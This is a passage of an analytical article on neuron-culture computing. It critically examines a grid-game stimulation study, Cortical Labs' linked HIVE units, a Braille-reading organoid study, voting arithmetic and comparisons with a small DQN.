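The previous input can be feedback, the culture's own last response, or nothing. The last option is included because living neurons also change spontaneously, so a change in b is not necessarily learning. The state stands for the strength of the synapses, the pattern of connections and everything else that affects how the culture responds. Nobody can read it directly, so the team had to infer learning from the moves.

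The electrode layout makes the task harder. The central encoding electrodes all pulse together and are equally far from the three decoding areas, so the input varies only in pulse rate, but the response is read from the location of the culture's activity. The software doesn't link slow pulses to the area for turning left, so the culture has to develop that connection.

Before adopting this layout, the team tried a worse one in the first stage of the study. The encoding electrodes were on one side of the chip and the decoding areas on the other, and uneven coverage by the neurons favoured some areas over others.

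Unlike the trained decoder in the Doom demonstration, the grid decoder only compares three counts and cannot learn to play the game by itself.

### One step, worked by hand

The grid has six rows and six columns, with a barrier around the edge. The character can move forward, turn left or turn right. Food appears on one square and moves to another when the character reaches it. The food's smell weakens exponentially with distance.

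If the character is facing up the grid and the food is three squares straight ahead, the smell signal is 0. With a range of 4 to 60 pulses per second, the encoding electrodes deliver 32 pulses per second for two seconds, or 64 pulses. Food on the left would produce 8 pulses in that time, and food on the right would produce 120.

The program then compares the spikes in each area with that area's usual activity. The counts in this table are invented to show the calculation.

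| Area | Spikes during the step | Usual number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Turn left | 121 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Turn right | 55 | 50 | 1.1 |

The character moves forward because activity in the forward area rose most above its usual level. The left area produced the most spikes, but it is always active.

The reward is 2 points for reaching the food and −0.2 for hitting a barrier. For any other move, it is the relative change in how strong the smell is. The character is now two squares from the food instead of three, so the smell is stronger and the reward is positive. Over the next four seconds, the electrodes deliver five bursts of about eight pulses each to the encoding and decoding regions.

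Suppose the food is to the left. The correct move is to turn left, but the list of moves suggests that the character stays on the same square while it turns. If so, the smell does not change and the reward is zero. The program gives random pulses for any reward of zero or less, so a correct turn would get the same feedback as a useless one, and only a forward move could earn the regular bursts. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their rules, but it fits what the cultures learned.

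### The search through 1,296 settings

Most of the study was a search for pulses that a culture can learn from. The team varied six settings and kept the decoding and the type of feedback the same. The number of "ticks" (short units of time) per step and the number of ticks per second are the two settings that control timing. At four ticks per step and two ticks per second, for example, encoding lasts two seconds.

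| Setting | Values tried | Kept for the second stage | In the final 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pulse rate (per second) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest pulse rate (per second) | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Current (millionths of an ampere) | 1, 2, 2.5 | 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pulse length (microseconds) | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80 | 40, 80 |
| Ticks per second | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
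| Ticks per step | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4 | 4 |

Multiplying the number of values in the first column of settings (4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) gives the 1,296 combinations. In the first stage, the team screened them in two groups of cultures, one of seven and one of nine, using 30-step games. Pooling several cultures' scores for each combination kept one unusual culture from deciding the result.

The second stage tested the 64 remaining combinations four times each, for 256 trials. It used ten new cultures in two groups of five. One group played a single game of 150 steps, while the other played five games of 30 steps with two minutes' rest between games. Altogether, 26 cultures spent about 4,000 hours on the task, or roughly 150 hours each.

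Twelve of the 64 combinations consistently led to improvement over the baselines. These 12 are every possible combination of the values in the table's last column (3 × 2 × 2). If they had succeeded by chance, they would almost certainly have been scattered among the 64, so the pattern suggests that these values do work better. Alternatively, the team may have narrowed the values one setting at a time, in which case the evidence for each of the 12 is weaker.

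The team trained a conventional program to predict which combinations of settings would score in the top 1% of the first stage, then measured how much each setting contributed to its predictions. The setting for the highest pulse rate had the largest effect, and moderate values of 40 to 60 pulses per second did best. Stronger currents, shorter pulses and faster steps also helped. This ranking is rough, because the top 1% of 1,296 combinations is only 13, or 26 if each group's scores count separately.

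The shape of a pulse seems to matter as well as its charge, which is current multiplied by time. The final combinations delivered 100 or 200 picocoulombs in each phase of a pulse. A weak, long pulse of 1 microampere for 160 microseconds falls between these at 160 picocoulombs, but no combination with such pulses reached the second stage.

The best settings may also lie outside the range the team searched, because the final current was the strongest on the list and one of the two final pulse lengths was the shortest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but say the trends they found show where to look next.

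### How much the cultures improved

The main score is the reward a culture earned divided by the maximum it could have earned. The baseline was spontaneous activity that the team had recorded from cultures and replayed through the decoder. With the best settings, cultures scored 3.6 times as much as this baseline in the single long game and 5.6 times as much in the five short ones. They also beat a DQN that had equally little practice.

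These multiples sound impressive partly because the baseline was low. A more intuitive measure, which the team calls agreement, is how often the move matched the signal: left for food on the left, forward for food ahead, and right for food on the right or behind. If a culture is learning, agreement should be above 33% and rise from game to game.

| Group | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 |
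|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Top 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Bottom 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Liquid without cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Zhou and colleagues report a clear progression from the third game onwards. But in the top 1%, agreement was the same in the fourth game as in the first, and almost all the gain came in the fifth. The top 10% improved more steadily, but only by about seven percentage points. The trials stopped after five games, so it is unclear whether the jump to 53% was the start of a further rise or an unusually good last game. The team thinks the cultures had probably not reached their limit.

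The cultures improved mainly at moving forward at the right moment. In the first game, the pulses mostly triggered spikes near the encoding electrodes, but by the fifth, activity had spread further into the decoding areas. This is what one would expect if the cultures had begun to carry the signal across the gap.

The team also found that five short games with rests produced better scores than one long game with the same number of steps. Rest may help neurons consolidate a change, but different cultures played the two formats. The short games also give a character stuck against a barrier a fresh start every 30 steps, while in the long game it can stay stuck.

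The breaks may also have helped the decoder, which compares each area's spikes with the spontaneous activity during the 60 interaction periods before each game. At two seconds each, these periods last two minutes, exactly as long as a rest. The decoder therefore had a new baseline for each short game, but only one for the whole long game, during which the culture's activity could drift away from it. To separate the effects, the team could pause the long game for two minutes every 30 steps without moving the character or updating the baseline.

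### What the controls rule out

The replayed recordings show that ordinary firing does not score well by accident. They contain the bursts and uneven activity of a real culture but do not react to the game. A live culture could still outscore them without learning if its fixed response to the pulses happened to suit the task. The main evidence against that explanation is that agreement rose, whereas a fixed response would give the same result in every game.

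As another control, the team ran the game on chips that held liquid but no neurons, to check for electrical artefacts like those in DishBrain's pilot tests. Agreement stayed at 10% or below, so the electronics could not solve the task alone. The score was far below the 33% expected from random moves, probably because a chip with almost no spikes keeps producing the same move, which leaves the character stuck. A culture can therefore beat this control without playing well.

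The team also took the best recordings and scrambled the decoding map, so that spikes in the "left" area might count as "forward". The improvement disappeared when averaged over all five wrong ways to match the three areas with the three moves, and the team concluded that performance depended on the correct map.

That average had to fall as the true map's agreement rate rose, though, so it adds no information beyond the true map's own result. At each step, exactly two of the six possible maps assign the matching move to the most active area, so the six agreement rates always add up to 200%. When the true map reached 52.8% in the fifth game, the other five had to average (200 − 52.8) / 5 = 29.4%, which is the figure the team reports.

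When the team swapped left and right but kept forward unchanged, agreement still rose from 33% to 41%, and the average gain per game was about two-thirds as large as with the true map. So most of the improvement did not depend on telling left from right. Zhou and colleagues also attribute it mainly to the forward move. The feedback rule would produce this result if correct turns never earned the regular bursts.

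Rescoring old recordings also can't show how a culture would adapt to a different map. For that, a live culture would have to play with left and right swapped and receive feedback on the moves it actually made.

### Could the improvement be luck?

Choosing the best results from a large search makes them look better than they are. If all 64 combinations in the second stage were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the 12 with the highest scores would still average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. That advantage would disappear if the team repeated the experiment with those 12.

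The two stages give some protection against this, because a fluke in one batch of cells would be unlikely to persist through all the changes between them. The four groups add up to 26 cultures, so no culture took part in both stages. The values that survived the first stage had to work in new cultures, with a different electrode layout and longer play. The first-stage cultures also contained both cortical and hippocampal neurons, while those in the second stage contained only cortical neurons.

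But the team chose the final 12 using results from the second stage, and the published scores come from that same stage, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. The top 1% is also very small, at about three of the 256 trials, or one combination if the ranking is by settings.

Selection could even make the cultures appear to learn when they haven't. If each culture's agreement drifted at random from game to game, the trials with the best total scores would tend to be those that drifted upwards, and the worst those that drifted downwards. The table shows this pattern, with the top groups rising and the bottom group falling. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret the fall as a sign that the cultures in the bottom group were adapting in a way that did not help with the task.

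The team tested whether the top groups improved faster than the others and found p values of 0.003 or less. These tests estimate how often a random division of the trials would produce such a large difference, but the trials were divided by score, so the tests do not address the problem. Averaging over several cultures and repeats helps more, because independent drifts tend to cancel. The most convincing check would be to choose the settings using two of the four repeats and measure learning in the other two.

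Another difficulty is that one trial may still affect a culture when the next begins. The team mixed up the order of the settings so that, for instance, high pulse rates did not always come late. But cultures rested for two minutes between trials, the same as between games. If they improve over five games by retaining what they learned through each rest, they can also carry that learning into a trial with different settings. Some combinations might then score well because of what the culture practised before.

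This effect is probably limited, since the top 10% of runs started at only 35% agreement. Cultures that carried a useful skill from trial to trial would have started much higher. Zhou and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out carry-over, and suggest varying the length of the rests to measure it. They also avoid calling the delayed improvement "memory", because their framework does not yet define that term.

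### Would the settings work in other cultures?

Zhou and colleagues report that learning also appeared in cultures they tested in different sessions. They conclude that the best settings can transfer from one culture to another, but they leave open to what extent.

One combination of settings may not suit every culture, since performance peaked when the team used the best settings for each one. In a system like HIVE, tuning 15 units separately would take far more time than copying one set of values to all of them. The study's testing averaged more than six days of continuous play per culture, and an operator would have to repeat any individual tuning whenever a new culture replaced an old one.

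It is also hard to tell why some settings worked. Feedback and encoding pulses had the same current and length, and feedback always lasted twice as long as encoding. A stronger current may therefore have helped because the culture could detect the signal better, or because the feedback had more effect. The team replies that it shared the settings deliberately because it was looking for properties of stimulation that help in general. Testing encoding and feedback separately would multiply the number of combinations.

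The culture receives one of three values and has to produce one of three moves. The task is so simple that a programmer could write a perfect rule for it in a few lines, telling the character to turn towards the food and then go forward. Every game in a trial also presents the food in the same sequence of places, so the cultures did not have to cope with new layouts. The team chose a simple signal to study the encoding without other complications, and because conventional programs can do well at the task, which makes them a stable comparison. The team does not claim that the method would work with a camera image or another rich signal.

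### The robot dog

According to Nield, a culture steered a robot dog towards a target in a separate demonstration from the grid study, but both used pulses to inform the neurons, spikes to choose a direction and electrical feedback. The neurons sit in a box a few metres from the robot, according to Coirault (2026), in *Des scientifiques ont connecté des neurones humains à un chien robot*.

Kagan told Nield that modern robots move very well but still struggle to decide where and when to act, and that neurons might eventually help with those decisions. The demonstration is a long way from that. It shows that a culture's activity can direct a physical machine, but not how well, because neither Nield nor WATTBA gives a success rate or a comparison with random spikes.

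In August 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego had connected an earlier robot dog to living neurons, using an organoid to make it turn away from obstacles, WATTBA reports. The robot changed direction within 50 milliseconds of the tissue receiving a signal. In the grid study, a step with the preferred settings took at least six seconds, most of which was feedback. That would be too slow for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle.

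## Why would several linked cultures do better than one?

Several cultures can beat one because they make different mistakes. When one gives a wrong answer, the others can often outvote it, even if the cultures don't affect one another. Seven cultures that are each right 80% of the time could reach 99% by voting if the test had at least four symbols. Cortical Labs' 99% result for seven linked units therefore doesn't require neurons in different machines to cooperate, although they may have done so.

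### How the units are joined

No living tissue connects the units, so any direct signal from one culture to another has to pass through software, which would turn the first culture's spikes into pulses for the second. Cortical Labs says the CL1 connects to outside systems through USB and other ports.

With about 60 electrodes per culture, the software could pass on only a rough summary of what the first culture was doing. Speed is less of a problem. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) reports that an existing system has detected a spike and sent a pulse in response in under 10 milliseconds.

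It is not publicly known whether HIVE relays spikes in this way, but cultures can influence one another without a relay. When several units choose the moves of one character on a grid, the character's new position determines what all of them receive next, so a culture whose vote changes the move also changes the input of the others. In the symbol test, the next symbol presumably didn't depend on the last answer, so the units may not have influenced one another unless their feedback depended on the group's answer.

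Some software has to coordinate the units. Barros and colleagues propose a framework for systems that pair a culture with an AI program, in which an "orchestrator" routes signals, assigns roles and merges outputs. The orchestrator does not work on the task itself and does not learn. The same restriction would be useful in a system like HIVE, because if the coordinating software learned which culture's output to use for each symbol, part of the group's improvement would come from the software rather than the cultures.

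### Combining the answers

The simplest way to use several cultures is to give them all the same input, decode an answer from each, and choose the most common answer. Software can also average the cultures' responses before choosing an answer. The table uses invented numbers for three cultures on the grid to show how the two methods can disagree. Each number is the activity in one area of the chip relative to its usual level.

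| Culture | Forward | Left | Right | Its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Forward |
| B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Left |
| C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Left |
| Average | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.0 | Forward |

A vote sends the character left by two to one, but averaging sends it forward because culture A responded much more strongly than the other two. Averaging works better if strong responses are more reliable than weak ones, but it lets one erratic culture with large bursts of activity outweigh the others.

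A third method is to train a single decoder on the spikes of all the cultures together, so that it relies on each culture for the symbols that culture distinguishes best. Unlike a vote, this decoder needs retraining when the cultures change.

### How accurate can a vote be?

Suppose that seven cultures each identify a symbol correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If there are only two possible symbols, the group is right whenever at least four cultures are right. The chance that exactly k of the seven are right is

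C(7, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(7 − k)

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k cultures out of seven.

| Cultures that are right | Ways to pick them | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 21 | 27.5% |
| 6 | 7 | 36.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 21.0% |
| At least 4 | | 96.7% |

With more symbols, the group does better still, because wrong votes scatter. Suppose there are ten symbols and each culture's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. Three correct votes are then usually enough, since the other four votes rarely agree on the same wrong symbol. Exactly three cultures are right 2.87% of the time, and the correct symbol wins 97.7% of those votes if the software breaks ties at random. Exactly two are right 0.43% of the time, and the correct symbol wins 55% of those. The total is

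96.67% + (2.87% × 0.977) + (0.43% × 0.55) ≈ 99.7%

The same calculation gives 98.5% for three symbols and 99.1% for four. A plain vote would therefore match HIVE's result if the test had four symbols that the cultures were equally likely to confuse.

With two symbols, a plain vote would fall slightly short of 99%, but seven cultures that were each right 86% of the time would reach it. A group could also reach 99% by luck. If the test had 100 symbols, a group with a true accuracy of 96.7% would get at least 99 of them right about one time in seven.

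A starting accuracy of 80% is plausible for single cultures, judging by the Dresden study of handwritten digits. Its best result, 95.6%, came from one culture with one carefully chosen set-up. When Schottlender and colleagues encoded the two digits in other ways in the same culture, the best sessions reached only 51% to 63% once feedback was on. The best encoding also dropped to 83.3% when the team used electrodes whose activity drifted over time. These figures all come from the best sessions, so an ordinary session probably scored lower.

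The Dresden culture's accuracy fell sharply, to 50.6%, when the team went from two symbols to four, where guessing would give 25%. Combining the votes of seven independent cultures with that accuracy would reach only about 75%. If HIVE's test had four or more symbols, its single units were already far better at the task than the Dresden culture.

### When cultures make the same mistakes

These calculations all assume that the cultures make mistakes independently. That is probably not quite true, because cultures that use the same encoding all receive the same flawed signal. The Dresden team, for instance, shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 4 by 4 to fit it on 16 electrodes. Some digits look much alike at that size, and combining the cultures' votes cannot restore detail that none of them received.

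The next table shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the gain. Each culture is still right 80% of the time overall, and there are two symbols. The only change is that on some symbols all seven cultures are wrong together.

| Symbols that all seven get wrong together | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| 5% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the cultures make all their mistakes together, so seven do no better than one. More symbols would not help much, because a vote cannot be right when every culture is wrong in the same way. If HIVE reached 99% by voting, its units almost never failed together.

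To check how much of the result comes from voting, Cortical Labs could record each unit's answers to the same symbols before linking, calculate what a vote would have scored, and compare that with the linked system's score. Training one decoder on all the unlinked recordings would give a stricter comparison. If the linked units still scored higher, linking would have changed something in the cultures.

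### Three organoids and the Braille alphabet

Researchers at the University of Bristol have shown that pooling can help even when the cultures don't cooperate. Their study appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026, ten days before the HIVE presentation. The earlier preprint, *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025), describes how they used brain organoids to tell the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet apart.

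A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each letter ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. The team divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. Software converted the strength and timing of the touch in each region into the number, length, strength and starting time of the pulses at its electrode. The software then counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second. A support vector machine, a conventional program that learns boundaries between categories, predicted the letter from the eight counts. To combine three organoids, the team gave each one the same pulses and fed the program all 24 counts together.

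| What the program read | Letters identified correctly |
|---|---|
| One organoid, in a separate test | 57% |
| Each of the three organoids alone | 59%, 62% and 67% |
| All three organoids together | 83% |
| The pulses themselves, without organoids | 82% |
| Guessing | 4% |

News reports compare the 83% with 61% for a single organoid, but the 61% appears to be the average of the four single results. The gain over the best single organoid is smaller but still large, at 16 percentage points.

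A simple vote among the organoids would produce most of that gain. Three independent voters with accuracies of 59%, 62% and 67% would reach about 77% on 26 letters, if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong letters and the software broke ties at random. The program probably did better than this because it read the spike counts directly, while a vote uses only each organoid's first choice. The organoids exchanged no signals and received no feedback, so they could not cooperate.

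The pulses already contained all the information about the letters, and the program could read it directly from them about as well as from three organoids. The table's 82% for the pulses and 83% for three organoids are too close for the difference to matter with 1,300 recordings. A single organoid lost a good deal of the information, and three together lost much less.

The three organoids did have an advantage when the team added one type of random noise. They stayed at 83%, while the program that read the pulses fell to 55%. With another type, which multiplied some values by three, the two were almost level at 68% and 65%. Liu and colleagues added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded. The test therefore shows that 24 counts from three organoids tolerate corrupted data well, but not that living tissue can filter noise out of an incoming signal.

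Nobody yet knows exactly why three organoids did better than one, according to the publisher's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026). The team suspects that the organoids respond to the same pulses in similar but not identical ways. In *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, Ferreira (2026) reports that Tianyi Liu, who led the study, compared them to three people who notice different details in the same object. The organoids may differ in their wiring, maturity and spontaneous activity. These differences also make it harder to build predictable, standardised systems, according to 张 (2026) in *三个人脑类器官协同“读懂”盲文字母* ("Three human brain organoids work together to 'read' Braille letters").

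The gain may simply come from combining several noisy readings. One organoid gives slightly different spike counts each time it receives the same pulses, and combining those counts improves accuracy even if they all come from the same organoid. The team could test this by sending each pattern to one organoid three times and giving the program all three responses. If accuracy rose to about 83%, differences between organoids would not be needed to explain the gain. In a related test, Liu and colleagues plan to measure how often the organoids make the same errors and how much each one adds to the group. They expect the benefit of adding organoids to shrink as new ones repeat what the others already provide.

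### Giving cultures different parts of the task

In HIVE's grid test, the units scored about 80% of the maximum when researchers assigned parts of the task to specialist groups, and about 70% when the units chose each move together.

Voting could explain much of the improvement from joint decisions. In the best runs of the single-culture grid study, 53% of moves matched the signal by the fifth game. Seven independent voters with that accuracy would choose the matching move about 72% of the time. Weaker cultures would gain less. In their first game, the same cultures matched the signal 39% of the time, and seven voters with that accuracy would reach only 45%. A vote can therefore make a large difference to play, although these percentages are not on the same scale as HIVE's scores.

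However, single cultures improved mainly at moving forward. If no culture in a group can tell left from right, a vote on which way to turn will be no better than a guess.

Specialist groups could help with this. In a simple version, which may not be the one Cortical Labs used, software sends the smell signal to a first group, which decides only whether the food is straight ahead. If the answer is yes, the character moves forward. Otherwise, a second group decides between left and right. Within each group, the cultures can vote.

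One advantage is that each culture has an easier decision to make. Suppose one culture decides which of two pairs a symbol belongs to, and a second chooses between the two symbols in that pair. If each is right 95.6% of the time, as in the Dresden test with zeros and ones, both will be right 0.956 × 0.956 = 91.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for one culture choosing among four classes. The real gain would probably be smaller, because zeros and ones are easy to tell apart and 95.6% was the best session. Schottlender and colleagues suggest that dividing the neurons into modules may help with larger numbers of classes.

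Specialist groups can also receive more precise feedback. In the single-culture game, the culture apparently never received the regular bursts for turning correctly. A group that only chose between left and right could receive them after every correct turn. Cultures that did the whole task could receive feedback this clear only if the scoring rule changed.

The drawback is that errors add up when decisions depend on one another. If each of the two groups is right 80% of the time, a turn is right only 64% of the time, since both groups have to be right. Specialisation helps only if the smaller questions are easy enough to make up for this.

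### Sharing one closed loop

Cultures have the most influence on one another when they share a closed loop and each controls part of the action. In a game like Pong, software might send the ball's position to two cultures, A and B. Spikes from A can only move the paddle up, and spikes from B can only move it down. The software adds the two and moves the paddle. Both cultures receive the same feedback after each hit or miss, and the next input depends on what both did.

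This arrangement can make learning harder. If B pushes the paddle down all the time, A receives random pulses for misses it could not prevent. But if B behaves consistently, A's connections could change until its output compensates for B's. That would be stronger cooperation than voting, because each culture's behaviour would depend on its partner's.

Barros and colleagues set a similar standard for a culture paired with an AI program. Each has to influence the other, and both have to change measurably as a result. They treat the idea that such a pair could do things neither could do alone as an untested hypothesis. The same standard could apply to two linked cultures. HIVE units that share a game probably do influence each other, but there are no public measurements of whether they change as a result.

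More influence between linked units isn't always better. Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, simulated 100 small robots made of springs, each with a different body. They joined the robots in pairs with connecting springs, trained those springs to keep each pair moving, and tested the pairs in 12 new environments, such as ice, sand and slopes. Pairs of different robots with loose connections coped best, and tightly connected pairs did poorly. The robots contained no neurons, so the result may not carry over to cultures. But it is a reason to test Cortical Labs' idea that more connections between units might improve performance, since they could also worsen it.

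### When one culture has a bad day

Voting makes a group more resilient for the same reason that it makes it more accurate. If one of seven cultures stops responding in the two-symbol test, six remain. At least four of them are right 90.1% of the time, and they split evenly 8.2% of the time. With random tie-breaking, the group's accuracy is

90.1% + (8.2% / 2) = 94.2%

Losing one of the seven cultures lowers the group's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, to 94.2%. Losing a second doesn't lower it further, because five voters cannot tie. Losing a third lowers it to 89.6%. In the example with ten symbols, the first loss lowers accuracy from 99.7% to 99.3%.

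A culture that performs badly for a day does even less harm. Its vote matters only when the other six are evenly split, which happens 8.2% of the time. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the group's accuracy drops by 20 × 0.082 = 1.6 percentage points, to about 95%. A system that used only that culture would lose all 20 points. This supports Cortical Labs' argument that a useful system should not depend on one culture working well every day.

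Cultures change over time. In later experiments on their Dresden project, Schottlender and colleagues found that activity had become concentrated in one part of the chip. Accuracy fell, and choosing the electrodes more carefully did not restore it. A group of linked cultures could keep working while an operator found or replaced such a culture.

Linking several cultures gives less protection if they all perform badly at the same time. Cultures from the same batch of cells would age together, and a bad batch of nutrient liquid could affect every unit that received it. Operators could reduce this risk by starting cultures on different dates and from different batches.

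Small specialist groups also lose more accuracy than one large group when a culture stops responding. If three cultures are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote between two options is right 89.6% of the time. With only two of them left, that falls to 80%. A system like HIVE might therefore have to choose between the higher score of specialist groups and the greater resilience of one large group, or move a spare culture into the weakened group and train it there.

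A trained decoder could be even more fragile, because if it has learned to rely on one culture for a particular symbol, it will keep doing so after that culture changes. Barros and colleagues write that reliable resilience "remains to be demonstrated" in systems that combine a culture with AI, and it has not been demonstrated in HIVE either.

### Could cultures divide the work unprompted?

The strongest claim about HIVE, as WATTBA reported it, is that the linked cultures divided the work without being trained to. This is more likely to have happened in the Pong-like game than in the grid test, where researchers set up the specialist groups.

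The claim is biologically plausible, because feedback in a shared game would favour any combination of behaviours that hits the ball. If culture A already tends to respond when the ball is high and culture B when it is low, the regular bursts after a hit could strengthen each tendency. Over many rallies, A would come to handle high balls and B low ones. This could happen without anyone assigning the roles or either culture receiving information about the other.

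But differences that existed before linking could also look like a division of labour. Suppose each culture favours either "up" or "down" by chance, with equal probability. Two cultures will favour different directions half the time. Among seven, both preferences will appear in 63 cases out of 64. A researcher who looks for a division of labour in a group of that size will therefore almost always find one, even if the cultures have learned nothing.

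The third possibility is that the cultures adapted to one another. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a culture gets a new partner:

| Explanation | Response to the ball after practice | Role with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| The cultures started out different | Unchanged | Stays the same |
| Shared feedback strengthened their differences | Same tendency, but stronger | Mostly stays the same at first |
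| The cultures adapted to one another | Depends on the partner | Changes to fit the new partner |

The company could run this test by recording a culture's responses before and after practice with one partner, then pairing it with a second partner with different tendencies. The decoding would again have to stay fixed.

A second test would replace the live partner with a recording of its spikes from an earlier game, which could not respond to the other culture. If the same division of work appeared, the cultures would not have needed to adapt to each other. If it appeared only with a live partner, that would be strong evidence of cooperation.

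Hein and Bongard faced the same problem with their simulated robots. Diverse pairs might have done well only because one of the two happened to suit each new environment. If so, the connecting springs should have learned to interfere as little as possible. Instead, they changed the weaker robot's movement more than the stronger one's, so having one suitable robot doesn't fully explain the pairs' success. A similar measurement in HIVE would show whether linking mainly changes the weaker cultures or leaves them all unchanged.

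Even then, it would matter which part of the system had changed. In the robot study, only the connecting springs learned, while the robots' controllers stayed fixed. HIVE's counterpart to those springs is the software between the units. If that software learned and the cultures did not, the system would have an effective division of labour, but the neurons would not have produced it.

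## Did HIVE outperform conventional AI?

HIVE outperformed one small conventional program at one simple task, according to Cortical Labs. On the grid, the DQN scored about 32% of the maximum, while linked units scored about 70% when they chose each move together and about 80% in specialist groups. Edwards points out that the result applies only to the AI model tested, although the headline of Thompson's article describes the living computers as outsmarting AI.

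The symbol test doesn't show whether HIVE outperformed conventional AI, because the public accounts give no score for a conventional program. Such programs passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the 1990s, but HIVE's symbols may have been easier or harder to recognize. A fair comparison would train a conventional program on the same electrical pulses that the cultures received. In the Bristol study of Braille letters, a program trained this way was about as accurate as three organoids together.

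The significance of the grid result depends on how good the DQN was. Cortical Labs has not published the size, settings or training time of HIVE's DQN. The best available guide is the DQN in the single-culture grid study by Zhou and colleagues.

### The DQN in the single-culture study

Each of the eight artificial neurons in this DQN's hidden layer multiplies the input by one adjustable number, adds another, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The output layer then estimates the value of each of the three moves. If the smell signal was the only input, the program had 43 adjustable numbers, 16 in the hidden layer and 27 in the output layer.

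After a move, a DQN compares its estimate of that move's value with a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimate at the next step)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes its adjustable numbers to move its estimate closer to the target.

If the food is on the left and the DQN turns left, the character gets no closer, so the reward is zero. But the food is now straight ahead, and the DQN may already have learned that moving forward is then worth, say, 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the target for the turn is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the DQN learns that turning was useful. A culture apparently receives random pulses after the same turn. The DQN therefore had an easier job in this respect, and it also received the smell signal as an exact number.

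Zhou and colleagues tested about 9,500 combinations of five settings, which control how strongly the DQN reacts to each result, how often it trains, how often it updates the copy of itself that it uses to calculate targets, how many random moves it still makes at the end, and how quickly it gets down to that number. They chose the settings that worked best with the same small amount of practice as the cultures had, so the DQN did not lose because of careless tuning.

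To match the cultures, the team let the program learn from each step only once, which was a handicap. A standard DQN stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly, so it usually learns more from the same experience.

With equal practice, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single game of 150 steps and 1.25 times as much in the five games of 30 steps. Antipov correctly describes these figures as score advantages of 18% and 25%. The percentages are relative, so a culture score of 40% and a DQN score of 32% would be an advantage of 25%. They are not win rates, because the cultures and the DQN never played against each other.

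The team found that these differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). However, it compared the same top percentage of settings for each learner, ranked by score. This favours the more erratic learner, because lucky runs raise its average more. Rerunning the best settings with new cultures, and with new random starting points for the DQN, would remove this bias.

### What happened with more practice

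The DQN scored low mostly because it had so little training. When Zhou and colleagues let it play up to 1,000 games instead of five, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum. Every version of the DQN needed at least about 20 games to match what the cultures achieved after five.

Nobody knows where the cultures would level off, because their trials ended after five games. A thousand games of 30 steps would take a culture about 50 hours at six seconds per step, plus 33 hours of rest with two-minute breaks between games. That is feasible, since each culture in the study played for about 150 hours, though under constantly changing settings. Keeping one good setting for 1,000 games would show whether a culture can reach 75% or stops improving much earlier.

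### Is equal practice a fair test?

The argument for equal practice is that it measures how much a learner gets out of each experience. Total time would be a poor measure, because a computer can simulate thousands of steps of a simple game in a second, while neurons need time to respond. *Human neurons just beat GPUs by 5,000x*, an episode of the podcast This Week in Startups, makes the same argument about GPUs, the chips commonly used to train AI. According to its description, Cortical Labs found that neurons need 5,000 times fewer steps, and GPUs win only by speeding up time 5,000-fold, which a robot cannot do.

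The description does not identify the task behind the figure of 5,000. On the grid, the cultures had a real but far smaller advantage, with the best DQN needing roughly four times as many steps.

A factor of four is also small enough that the cultures' slowness matters, even on a robot. The table estimates how long each learner would need to reach the score that cultures reached after five games, assuming 150 steps for the culture and 600 for the DQN. Each of the culture's steps includes six seconds of stimulation as well as the move, and the culture rests for eight minutes in total.

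| Time for each move | Culture | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (simulation) | 23 minutes | Seconds |
| 1 second | 26 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 36 minutes | 50 minutes |

The culture would learn sooner than the DQN only if each move took longer than about three seconds. The calculation does not include training the DQN in a simulation before putting it on the robot, which would save much of that time. Nield describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient.

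Comparing systems after equal practice matters most when each attempt is expensive or dangerous and there is no good simulation. For a robot that learns by falling over, for example, the number of falls may matter more than the number of minutes. The grid is already a simulation, so a program can practice there with almost no time or expense.

The interaction budget also leaves out the experience used to find good settings. The search took more than 4,000 hours for the cultures. For the DQN, it covered 9,500 combinations at 150 steps each, or about 1.4 million steps if each combination was run once, which an ordinary computer could probably simulate within a few hours. An operator who had to repeat the search for each new task would gain little from the culture's advantage of a few hundred steps. If the settings carry over to new tasks and new cultures, the search needs to be done only once,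 but the study tested only one task.

The cultures and the DQN may not have had equal practice. A DQN normally starts from random numbers, but a culture in the second stage of the study had usually played in many earlier trials with other settings. Even if little skill carried over from those trials, the earlier stimulation could have made the culture quicker to learn. Testing cultures that have never played before would settle whether it did.

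### Does the comparison carry over to HIVE?

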